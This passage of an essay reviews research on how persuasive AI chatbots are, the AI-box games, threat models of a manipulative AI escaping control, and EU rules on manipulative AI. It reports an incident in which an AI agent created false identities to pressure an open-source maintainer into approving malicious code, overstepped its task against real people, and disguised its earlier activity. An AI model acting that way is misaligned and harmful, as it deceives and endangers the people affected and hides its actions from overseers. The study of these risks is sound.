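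Other experiments suggest that the claims AI persuaders make explain only part of their effect. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Conversations with four of the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, so the chatbots may have done better partly because people spent longer with them. In the same experiment, instructing the models to rely on information reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13 and made little difference to the other three.

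In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) suspect that confidence also helps, because a model's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" partly explained its lead over human persuaders. But in the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI models won while using fewer such words. The number of claims best explains that result, though it may not explain the results for every model or task.

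### Size, training and personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how steeply persuasiveness rises with the size of a model, which affects whether the companies with the most computing power will have the best persuaders. Their three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different further training.

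The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations, with the listener's attitude measured before and after each one, to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's attitude. In this direct form of optimised persuasion, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the second model selected the one with the largest predicted effect.

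The method added 2.3 points on average to the persuasive effect of two openly available models. The smaller one went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily. So the method helped most with cheap models that almost anyone can run, and both a tenants' group with £500 and a fraudster could benefit from it.

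Instructions mattered about as much as this training. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to imitate the sympathetic canvassing that Marshall finds disrespectful, were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the listener's initial attitude and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. A likely explanation is that conversation already allows a good deal of tailoring. If Maria mentions that her mother takes the bus to hospital, the chatbot can use that detail without having been given it in advance. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*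 (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones.

### True claims and false ones

Fact-checking software, which the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive model in the form released by its developer. When it was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points for those initially opposed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

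The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign that asks a model for as many facts as possible might therefore get many false claims, even if it never asks for them.

In the 2026 contest, whether listeners felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were also about as strongly associated as true ones with persuasion and with listeners' sense of having learned a lot. Mill's argument depends on challenges that sometimes expose errors, and a listener alone with one fluent persuader is apparently poorly placed to make them. Adding a rival persuader, as in the debate experiments, may improve accuracy more than relying on the listener to detect false claims.

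The same abilities can also correct false beliefs. The message about phone masts resembles an actual theory, which falsely linked 5G masts to the coronavirus and led to scores of arson attacks in 2020. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days or weeks of the event, some of them discussed their theory with a chatbot that asked for their reasons, offered evidence and acknowledged what was still unknown. The researchers concluded that it could counter such theories while they were still forming. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

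### Persuading people either way

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether an AI persuader can lead people to either of two opposite conclusions. They paid people to answer two-option quiz questions, and paid human persuaders to steer some of them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Other quiz takers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as their persuader.

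People who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. This rose to 45% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and fell to 18% when it argued for the right one. Claude misled people more often than the human persuaders did, but most people still got the answer right when it tried to deceive them. People also became warier of Claude, whose lead of about 13 points over the human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question. Those who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less inclined to follow it afterwards. In a follow-up study, another model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly better than people only at deception.

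People seem easier to steer when they choose between two defensible options than when they answer quiz questions, which have correct answers. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"), an article on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. At several points they had to choose between two reasonable methods, and a coin toss had decided which one the agent would favour. Analysts abandoned their initial preference 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other method, compared with 6% when it favoured the same one. About half regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

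Anthropic had deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual, and fifty people is a small sample. The agents had less influence over the final decision on whether to expand the programme, when the analysts could compare their results with a fixed threshold. Even so, the analysts' choices of method are closer than the quiz answers to the case that troubles Scanlon's argument, because a coin toss strongly influenced what competent adults concluded. Both methods were acceptable, however, and swaying a choice between them is much less than being able to talk someone into a grave act or its opposite with equal ease.

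### Agreeing, signing and giving

Most of these experiments measured people's stated opinions, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured their behaviour. Across two studies, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most of them, the model argued for one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

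The versions of the AI persuader that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. Telling a model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the strategies. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, but they compared only fifteen conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

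A plausible explanation is that the two measures reflect changes in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Supporters can be persuaded to act without changing their minds, so a study that measures only opinions can miss this effect. This also limits what we can learn about behaviour from the contest over British policy.

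The fourth experiment in that contest therefore used real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. Afterwards each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. Most of Claude's 14.7p lead came from larger gifts, though slightly more people also gave something.

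### Guilt, fear and false urgency

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics make a model more persuasive. Their 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Each considered a public policy, how to divide an investment between two funds, or which of two food supplements to take. A third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear, social pressure and false urgency.

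In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of these tactics when it was told to use them, and 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded about policy, and both did better than the cards. In parts of the other tasks, the instruction to manipulate did help, leading more people to strengthen their existing view about investments and to change their minds about supplements. The results varied by country, with India usually differing from the other two countries.

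Both versions of the model hid their aim, so both were already manipulating people on the hidden-influence account. The experiment shows that when a model hides its aim, also using guilt and fear often makes it little more persuasive. It did not test how persuasive the same model would have been if it had said at the start which option it was promoting.

### Telling people that it is a machine

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. Support rose almost exactly as much among readers who saw the AI label as among those who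 saw no label, and a true difference of more than about two points is unlikely. Older people were a partial exception, because messages labelled as AI-written persuaded them less than messages labelled as human-written.

The study dates from July 2024 and used single messages about policies on which few people have firm views. In a conversation, knowing that the other party is a machine may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued with people about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. They apparently saw little point in trying to convince a machine. An AI label can still tell people something they are entitled to know, but there is little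 evidence that it protects them from persuasion.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners from their contest again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 answered the same questions a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI models had initially moved these people by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The human persuaders had initially moved them by 7.3 points, but that effect was no longer detectable. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

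The 2025 experiments found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month, so much of the fading probably happens early. Repeated conversations might keep an effect alive, but these studies did not test that. Fading makes it harder to change a country's opinions permanently with one round of chats, but it protects much less against a persuader who can choose the date. If a campaign reaches a voter the evening before an election, the effect only needs to last until she votes. If it asks her for a donation, the effect only needs to last until she gives the money.

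### Outside the paid survey

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part and gave the persuader their attention. Getting the general public's attention may be harder than persuading people who are already listening. If a chatbot moved each listener by 13 points but only one voter in a hundred would talk to it, it would shift the electorate by an average of 0.13 points. An advertisement that moved its viewers by half a point and reached half of all voters would shift the electorate by 0.25 points.

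Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all had a superhuman persuader, we should see it working, and that there is no evidence of this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. The absence of visible effects is some evidence that reaching people matters more than skill at persuading them, though it would be stronger evidence if anyone were measuring those effects well. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but neither they nor the people behind covert operations have much reason to publish controlled trials. A field experiment that randomly assigned voters to real campaign chatbots and recorded what the voters did would be far more informative than another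 paid survey.

The acts in these studies were also mild. People signed petitions for causes such as nuclear disarmament, gave a few pence to a children's charity or considered an invented supplement. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Even if such experiments were ethical, acts as rare as the arson in the phone-mast example would probably not show up in 18,978 conversations.

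We can't fill that gap by extrapolating from effects on policy opinions, because those effects poorly predicted even who would sign a petition. Existing supporters were the most likely to be persuaded to sign, which suggests asking about people who already sympathise with a violent cause but have not acted. But signing takes only a minute and an email address, and someone who signs after a friendly conversation may be no closer to hurting anyone.

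## The superintelligent manipulator and its distance from present systems

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, used the heading "Superpersuasion" for its report that AI had outperformed debaters and canvassers. Others use the word for a system that could persuade a prison guard to open the cells or a country to go to war. A model's lead of about five points over champion debaters on a 100-point scale does not show that it could do either.

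The imagined persuader could have any of three levels of ability. An *expert-beating* persuader moves people further, on average, than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. A *general* persuader can get most people to believe or do most things if it has enough time with them. An *irresistible* persuader can get anyone to believe or do anything.

AI models can already out-persuade human experts, at least in text conversations about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a less than one in a thousand chance that a new recruit from any of their groups of debaters and online workers would beat the models. The models' lead held on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined. But outperforming people at this task does not show that a model could persuade anyone of anything. Nearly half of the listeners who began by opposing a policy ended up supporting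 it, but the debaters had picked those ten policies because they expected to argue them well, and most of the change had faded ten months later.

Disputes about AI persuasion often confuse different strengths of persuasion. Sceptics point out that nobody can talk just anyone into just anything, then dismiss the whole subject, though their point counts only against an irresistible persuader. Believers treat evidence that models beat debaters as if it showed that an AI could talk a guard into handing over his keys. The LessWrong essay *My brush with superhuman persuasion* states that frontier AI does not yet show superhuman persuasion. That contradicts the contest results only if "superhuman" means able to beat experts.

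People also disagree about which methods count as manipulation. Some include bribery and blackmail, which makes the strongest claims about a superintelligent manipulator easier to believe. But the free speech principle never covered threats or bribes, so it faces a new problem only from a system that succeeds by methods it normally protects.

How persuasive an AI must be to be dangerous depends on whom it needs to persuade. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the uses of this power as escaping human control, winning support and encouraging people to act as the AI wants. An AI that starts with poor social skills might use its skill at AI research to improve them. It might need to persuade only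 one engineer to escape, but it would need to persuade a large share of the voters to win a referendum.

### The AI-box games

The best-known evidence offered for an irresistible persuader comes from a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, proposed in 2002. He was arguing with people who wanted to keep an advanced AI on a sealed computer that could communicate only by text. He thought the AI would persuade its keeper to release it. When they replied that no words could make them do that, he offered to play the AI himself.

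The other player, called the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours and would receive $10 for refusing to let the AI out, or $20 in the second game. Yudkowsky could lie and invent evidence. Under the rules he later wrote down, if the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could say that the AI had supplied one. Yudkowsky could not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count. The gatekeeper could ignore every argument and keep typing "no". Both players agreed never to reveal what they had said.

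Both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he then played three more games against people who offered much larger stakes, in one case $5,000, winning the first and losing the other two. Other players have had mixed results. A player called Tuxedage reported wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but later lost two games as the AI to gatekeepers who had paid to play.

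Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept his argument secret so that readers could not tell themselves they would have resisted it. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would work on a person with more to lose than $20. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises another doubt, that the world would look different if a few hours of talk could easily wear down a firm commitment. Prisoners, for example, have years to talk to their guards, who very rarely let them out.

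The games do weaken one sceptical argument, because the first two gatekeepers were confident that nothing could persuade them and both were wrong. Someone may be unable to think of an argument that would change their mind even though one exists. But Yudkowsky was defending the claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and three wins in five games by a human are very weak support for that.

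### Arguments from history

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that an AI could do much better than the most successful cult leaders in history. Another blogger, Scott Alexander, replied that people stop using the term "cult leader" for anyone who succeeds on a larger scale. Hitler joined a party of fifty-five members and was ruling Germany within fourteen years. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends and led Arabia by the time he died. Alexander also thought it odd to assume that the most persuasive person so far marks the limit of persuasion, just as an ancient Athenian who had known only mild winters would have been wrong to conclude that nothing could be colder.

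Alexander is right about limits, but his examples support a weaker conclusion than they seem to. Street fighters and an economic collapse helped Hitler, yet his party never won more than about 37% of the vote in a free national election. Once in power he could silence his opponents, so his later popularity is little evidence of what he could have achieved by argument while they could still answer. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that demagogues succeed largely by voicing opinions their audiences already hold. Thousands of people have probably wanted that kind of power and failed to talk their way into it, but historians write mostly about the few who succeeded.

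Those few also pursued power unusually hard, so luck does not explain everything. A patient system could wait for a crisis, or support several ambitious politicians and drop the ones who made no progress.

A better argument for a general persuader is that it could combine the abilities of many ordinary persuaders. Suppose twenty of them have different styles, and each could win 5% of the public over to some cause. A system that could imitate all twenty, and work out which style suited whom, would win over everybody if each style worked on a different 5%. If being open to one style made people neither more nor less open to the others, it would win over 64%. If the same 5% were open to all twenty, it would win over only that 5%. I know of no measurement of this overlap for persuading people to commit any grave act, and it can't be worked out from the records of famous leaders, because each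 of them addressed a different public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought in 2020 that much weaker tools would matter sooner. One was a coach that follows a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next. The strongest tool on his list was a message that makes its target agree to a request or even change sides in a conflict. He presumed this would not work on people, but it might work on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy of one and experiment on it repeatedly until a message worked, which is impossible with a person. Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, though he had not ruled out something more extreme.

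### Why sceptics doubt it

A persuader first needs people's attention. The rules of the AI-box game forbid the gatekeeper to walk away, though that is most people's first response to a stranger who pesters them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Identity checks may also keep automated accounts off the services where people talk.

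People who do listen interpret what they hear through what they already believe. If a stranger gives Maria a brilliant argument for burning down the tram depot, she will probably conclude that it has a flaw she hasn't found. That is good reasoning, because if the stranger could argue equally well for anything, the brilliance of this argument is no reason to believe it. The cap on persuading a rational listener applies to such a persuader too. Even captivity and long pressure may not change people's minds. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors put American prisoners through months of political instruction, and only 21 refused to go home.

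Firm opinions offered less protection in the contest over British policy. The AI models beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among listeners who began fairly unfavourable to the position and by 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable, though the latter had less room to move. Knowing more about the issue cut the lead only from 7.0 to 5.4 points. But most people hold their policy opinions less firmly than their belief that they should not kill anyone.

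Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests. They check claims against what they know, and ask whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. A persuader known for talking people into anything would struggle to win anyone's trust. This defence is weaker if listeners don't know who is speaking. In the experiments, labelling messages as AI-written made little difference. A coach like the one Kokotajlo described would also let a system speak through somebody's friend.

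A persuader also needs to learn what works, which is difficult for rare acts. Suppose a system is testing whether a new message increases the number of arsonists from one in 100,000 people to three. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, it would need to try each version on nearly 800,000 people. About thirty people in the trial would commit arson, which might alert the police. Detecting a rise in the share of people who donate from 20% to 22% would take only about 6,500 people for each version. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests that a company could get plenty of feedback by training a model on what real users buy. Simulated users would be cheaper, but the model might learn tricks that work only on the simulation.

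Listeners may also have help. Maria could ask her own AI assistant what a message leaves out, and the assistant could find the auditor's report without being as clever as the persuader. If an equally skilled system argued the opposite case, neither could be irresistible, because they could not both succeed. A persuader can therefore be irresistible only if it has no effective rival, which depends on who else has such systems as well as on how clever it is.

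Finally, persuasion may have a low ceiling, like noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a careful child, and unlike chess, where programs easily beat every grandmaster. People have been persuading and resisting one another throughout human evolution, so they may be closer to the ceiling in persuasion than in mathematics. But the AI models' lead seems to come from making 37 factual claims in fourteen minutes, which evolution did not equip anyone to do.

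Together, these objections make an irresistible persuader very doubtful. A general persuader seems harder to rule out, especially one that people choose to talk to every day. A companion chatbot already has its users' attention and often their trust, and its maker can see what keeps them talking.

### If the listener's judgement makes no difference

Suppose the sceptics are wrong and such a persuader exists. The argument that it would fall outside the free speech principle has three premises.

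1. The free speech principle protects persuasion that leads to harm because listeners judge what they hear, and their judgement affects what they do.
2. When a superintelligent manipulator persuades them, their judgement no longer affects what they do.
3. A protection lapses where the reason for it is absent.
4. So the principle does not protect the superintelligent manipulator's persuasion.

Premise 1 describes Scanlon's 1972 theory fairly well, but it leaves out the argument from distrust of censors, which could count against a ban even if listeners were defenceless.

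Premise 2 needs a test of when the listener's judgement affects the outcome. One test keeps the speaker's aim fixed and changes the facts that the listener could use to judge. If a persuader gets as many people to burn phone masts when the evidence plainly shows that the masts are harmless as when it shows that they are dangerous, the listeners' judgement is making no difference. This test is better than asking whether the speaker could have led the listener to do the opposite. A local resident can send almost any tourist left or right when asked the way to the station, and believing the answer shows no lack of judgement.

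The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a rough version of this test. An irresistible persuader would get people to choose its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. People chose the answer Claude argued for about 37 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. People who took the quiz alone chose the right answer about 40 points more often than the wrong one. So although Claude changed many answers, whether an answer was right affected people's choices almost as much as when they answered alone.

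Premise 3 is true of reasons but less clearly true of rules. A driver on an empty road must still obey the speed limit, because the limit would not work if drivers could ignore it whenever they thought it pointless. A legal right to speak may likewise need to cover some speech that the reasons for the right don't cover, unless somebody can reliably identify the exceptions. Even where the protection lapses, a government needs a reason to interfere, and it would have little reason to stop a superintelligent manipulator from persuading everyone to test their smoke alarms.

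One reply to the argument is that the case is impossible. If so, lawmakers can ignore it. But philosophers who claim that a principle holds whatever the persuader can do still have to answer it, because their claim covers imaginary persuaders too. The reply is much stronger against an irresistible persuader than against a general one. If a general persuader left most people's judgement with very little influence over grave acts, most of the problem would remain.

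A defender of free speech could instead accept the case and add a condition to the principle, so that it protects persuasion only while listeners' judgement can still affect what they do. Mill's exception for the mob outside the corn dealer's house and Godfrey-Smith's proviso that speech must leave the receiver's choice intact already work something like this. Stating the condition clarifies what evidence would count for or against protection. But censors could abuse it, because anyone who loses an argument can say that the winners' supporters had stopped thinking. To limit that, the condition would have to refer to a test like the one with changed facts, so that a censor could not remove protection just by showing that people had reached a conclusion the government disliked.

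Whoever enforces the condition must identify the manipulator's speech, and is equally exposed to it. An official would have to read the conversations or rely on witnesses who had taken part in them. An irresistible persuader could convince the official that its messages were harmless and that its critics were the manipulators. The persuader would then, in effect, decide whose speech was restricted.

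That is a strong objection to judging such speech case by case, but a weaker one to a rule that people adopt before the system is running and can apply without talking to it. The objection is also weaker when the persuader is less powerful. If the system is only better than expert human persuaders, officials can read a transcript slowly, check its claims and ask colleagues who have not seen it. Yudkowsky suggested a variant of the AI-box game in which the AI would have to convince a whole committee, and there is reason to think that would be harder. If the persuader is irresistible, though, the objection applies as much to protecting its speech as to restricting it, because the system might have persuaded the voters and judges who decided to leave it unrestricted.

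### What a limiting case can prove

If Scanlon's 1972 argument leads to the wrong conclusion about an irresistible persuader, then it never supported protecting every kind of persuasion, even though it led to the right conclusion about pamphlets. This would reveal a limit of the argument, but it would not settle how much listeners' judgement still affects what they do when a present-day chatbot talks to them.

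Many small differences in persuasive power can add up to a large one even when no single step matters much, just as day turns into night without any minute at which it becomes dark. Two arguments that link Abrams's leaflet to the irresistible persuader by small steps therefore fail. In the first, a message slightly more persuasive than the leaflet deserves the same protection, as does one slightly more persuasive than that, and so on until the irresistible persuader is protected too. The second begins with the premise that the irresistible persuader deserves no protection, and uses steps of the same size to strip protection from Abrams.

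A persuader's power also varies with the listener, the request and the time available. The same system might be irresistible when it urges a lonely teenager who wants a reason to stay online to do so, yet fail to persuade a retired magistrate to commit murder. No single score could mark the point at which listeners' judgement stops mattering in both cases.

A small improvement in persuasion may still have a much larger effect if it crosses a threshold. Kokotajlo thought it would be a big deal if a tool made ideas spread 10% better. Suppose each person who receives a rumour passes it on to an average of 0.95 others. A campaign that sends it to 1,000 people will reach about 20,000 in total before the rumour dies out. With a 10% improvement, each person passes it on to an average of 1.045 others, and the rumour keeps growing until too many people have already heard it. But the threshold also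 depends on how many people each reader knows and trusts, so a rule based only on the persuader's skill would miss it. Legislators who want a clear line have to choose one, as they do with the voting age, and defend it by its results.

### How far present systems are from the limit

The earlier findings about feeds and AI persuaders can be set beside what the imagined system would have to do.

| | Engagement-driven feeds | AI persuaders | Superintelligent manipulator |
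|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Continued use of the service | A belief or act that someone has chosen | Any belief or act |
| Source of content | Mostly other users | The model | The system itself |
| Feedback | Every click, reply and pause | The listener's replies, and in some training the change in attitude | As much as it needs, by assumption |
| Dialogue | None | Yes, usually in text | Yes |
| Effect size | From undetectable to about 5 points on some political opinions | About 13 points on policy opinions after one conversation | Enough to settle what most or all listeners do |
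| Duration | Changes in whom people follow outlasted the ranking, but little is known about opinions | About 2 of 13 points left after ten months | As long as it needs, by assumption |
| Evidence of harmful acts | Disputed, as in Myanmar | A few cases such as Chail's, with uncertain causes | None, because the system is imaginary |

An average shift of 13 points measures how far people moved along an opinion scale, whereas the superintelligent manipulator is defined by how many people it could get to act. These measures have no common unit, so we cannot say that present AI persuaders are 13% of the way to the limit. Someone already on the verge of acting might need a shift of only one point, while someone else might still not act after a shift of fifty.

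Feeds learn from the behaviour of millions of people but cannot converse, while the AI persuaders in the experiments had almost no data on what listeners did after the conversation. A chatbot trained on what its users went on to do over several months could both converse and learn from behaviour. It would probably come closer to general persuasion than any system in the table, particularly for common acts such as buying and voting, though rare acts would still be difficult to learn about.

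### The maintainer who refused

Researchers cannot ethically ask an AI persuader to talk people into serious harm, but in July 2026 one tried to without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* from August explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

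In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer, who refused to approve the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

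Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it did so because it was pursuing a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task seem impossible by permitted means. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real, or how often agents would behave like this under other conditions. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not previously seemed necessary.

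The incident shows that a present system can use manipulation to pursue a harmful end without any person choosing that method. It is much weaker evidence of how persuasive the system is. The maintainer could inspect the code instead of relying on what the false identities said about it, whereas listeners to a political argument often have no such check. One refusal is also little evidence of the success rate. If the approach worked only once in a hundred attempts, an agent that tried it on 300 similar projects would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That would take no more skill than an ordinary confidence trickster has. No free speech principle protects a person who uses false identities to get malicious code into other people's software.

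## Restricting the method of persuasion, and the case against it

The AISI agent's creation of false identities was reason enough to stop it, regardless of the merits of the code it was recommending. Governments could try to regulate all optimised persuasion on the same basis, restricting the methods persuaders use but not the opinions they promote. Anyone could still argue for any position by permitted means. Of the proposals for regulating AI persuaders, this one is most directly aimed at preserving the free speech principle.

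A rule fits the proposal if the reason for it would still apply when the belief a message spreads is true and good to hold. The ban on subliminal advertising in EU broadcasting law passes this test, because the reason for it is as good when the product is fruit as when it is beer. A ban on telling voters that trams go over budget fails, because it has no point if trams do go over budget. The test covers a rule's justification as well as its wording, because legislators can write a neutral-sounding rule against whatever method their opponents use.

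A rule can pass this test and still be a bad one. In the 1930s several American towns banned handing out leaflets in the street because leaflets became litter. That reason has nothing to do with opinions, but the Supreme Court struck down the bans in *Schneider v. State* (1939) because the towns could have punished people who littered instead. A rule about method must also leave people with other good ways to make their case. Burniston (2025) has this in mind when proposing that American regulators require labels on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures) in political advertisements. Burniston calls such rules content-neutral, but American courts might disagree, because they often treat a rule that singles out political speech as based on content even if it applies equally to every party.

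### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if several other conditions are met. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban. Radel-Cormann (2025) describes these guidelines as non-binding in *Prohibited AI practices*. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

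The message that reached Maria at twenty to midnight, when she was least likely to question it, shows how much each condition excludes.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | The Commission's reading | The midnight message |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | | Met, if AI chose the hour |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No human need intend to deceive | Arguable |
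| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Borrowed from EU consumer law | Arguable, and needs evidence that tiredness mattered |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | | Hard to prove for any one voter |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Systems unlikely to cause such harm are in principle outside the ban | Probably not met by a vote on a tram |

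The law firm DLA Piper (2025) matches most of these readings to paragraphs of the guidelines. The reading on intent is surprising, since "purposefully" seems to require that somebody had a purpose. The Commission requires only that the system uses the techniques, so the ban could reach the charity whose chatbot learned to make donors feel guilty without anyone choosing that. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban also covers people who know that a technique is subliminal but cannot resist it, so it does not depend entirely on secrecy. That case would be hard to explain on the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

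Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or, as the disability-services network EPR paraphrases it, their "specific socio-economic situation". The system must also materially distort behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely, but nobody has to show that the technique was subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. A chatbot that pressed a pensioner with dementia to empty her savings account would be a clear case. The list of vulnerabilities is short and does not include tiredness or loneliness.

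The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", in which a system may appeal to emotion as well as reason but explains its objectives and how it works. A chatbot that tells Maria it works for the campaign against the tram comes close to that standard. The AI persuaders in most of the experiments would not have met it, but failing it is illegal only if the other conditions also hold. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the guidelines as saying that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative" so long as it avoids the banned techniques and doesn't exploit vulnerabilities.

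The conditions about technique pass the test, because impairing someone's ability to decide is objectionable even if they end up deciding well. The condition about harm is more complicated. It narrows the ban, so that a manipulative reminder to test a smoke alarm stays legal, but whether a decision does significant harm can itself be a political question. Someone who thinks a party's immigration policy would ruin lives could argue that votes for the party cause significant harm, and then look for a manipulative technique in its campaign. The campaign's legality could then depend on an official's opinion of the party. A regulator could avoid this by establishing that a manipulative technique was used before considering harm, and by not counting the results of a lawful vote as harm.

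### Targeting, fakes and reminders

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, restricts a method and doesn't require proof of harm. Campaigns may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to that use. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, even with consent. Each advertisement must be labelled with who paid for it and whether it was targeted. Jones (2021), in *Persuasion or manipulation?*, argued that regulators needed to say where legitimate campaigning ends, and this regulation draws part of that line without having to define manipulation.

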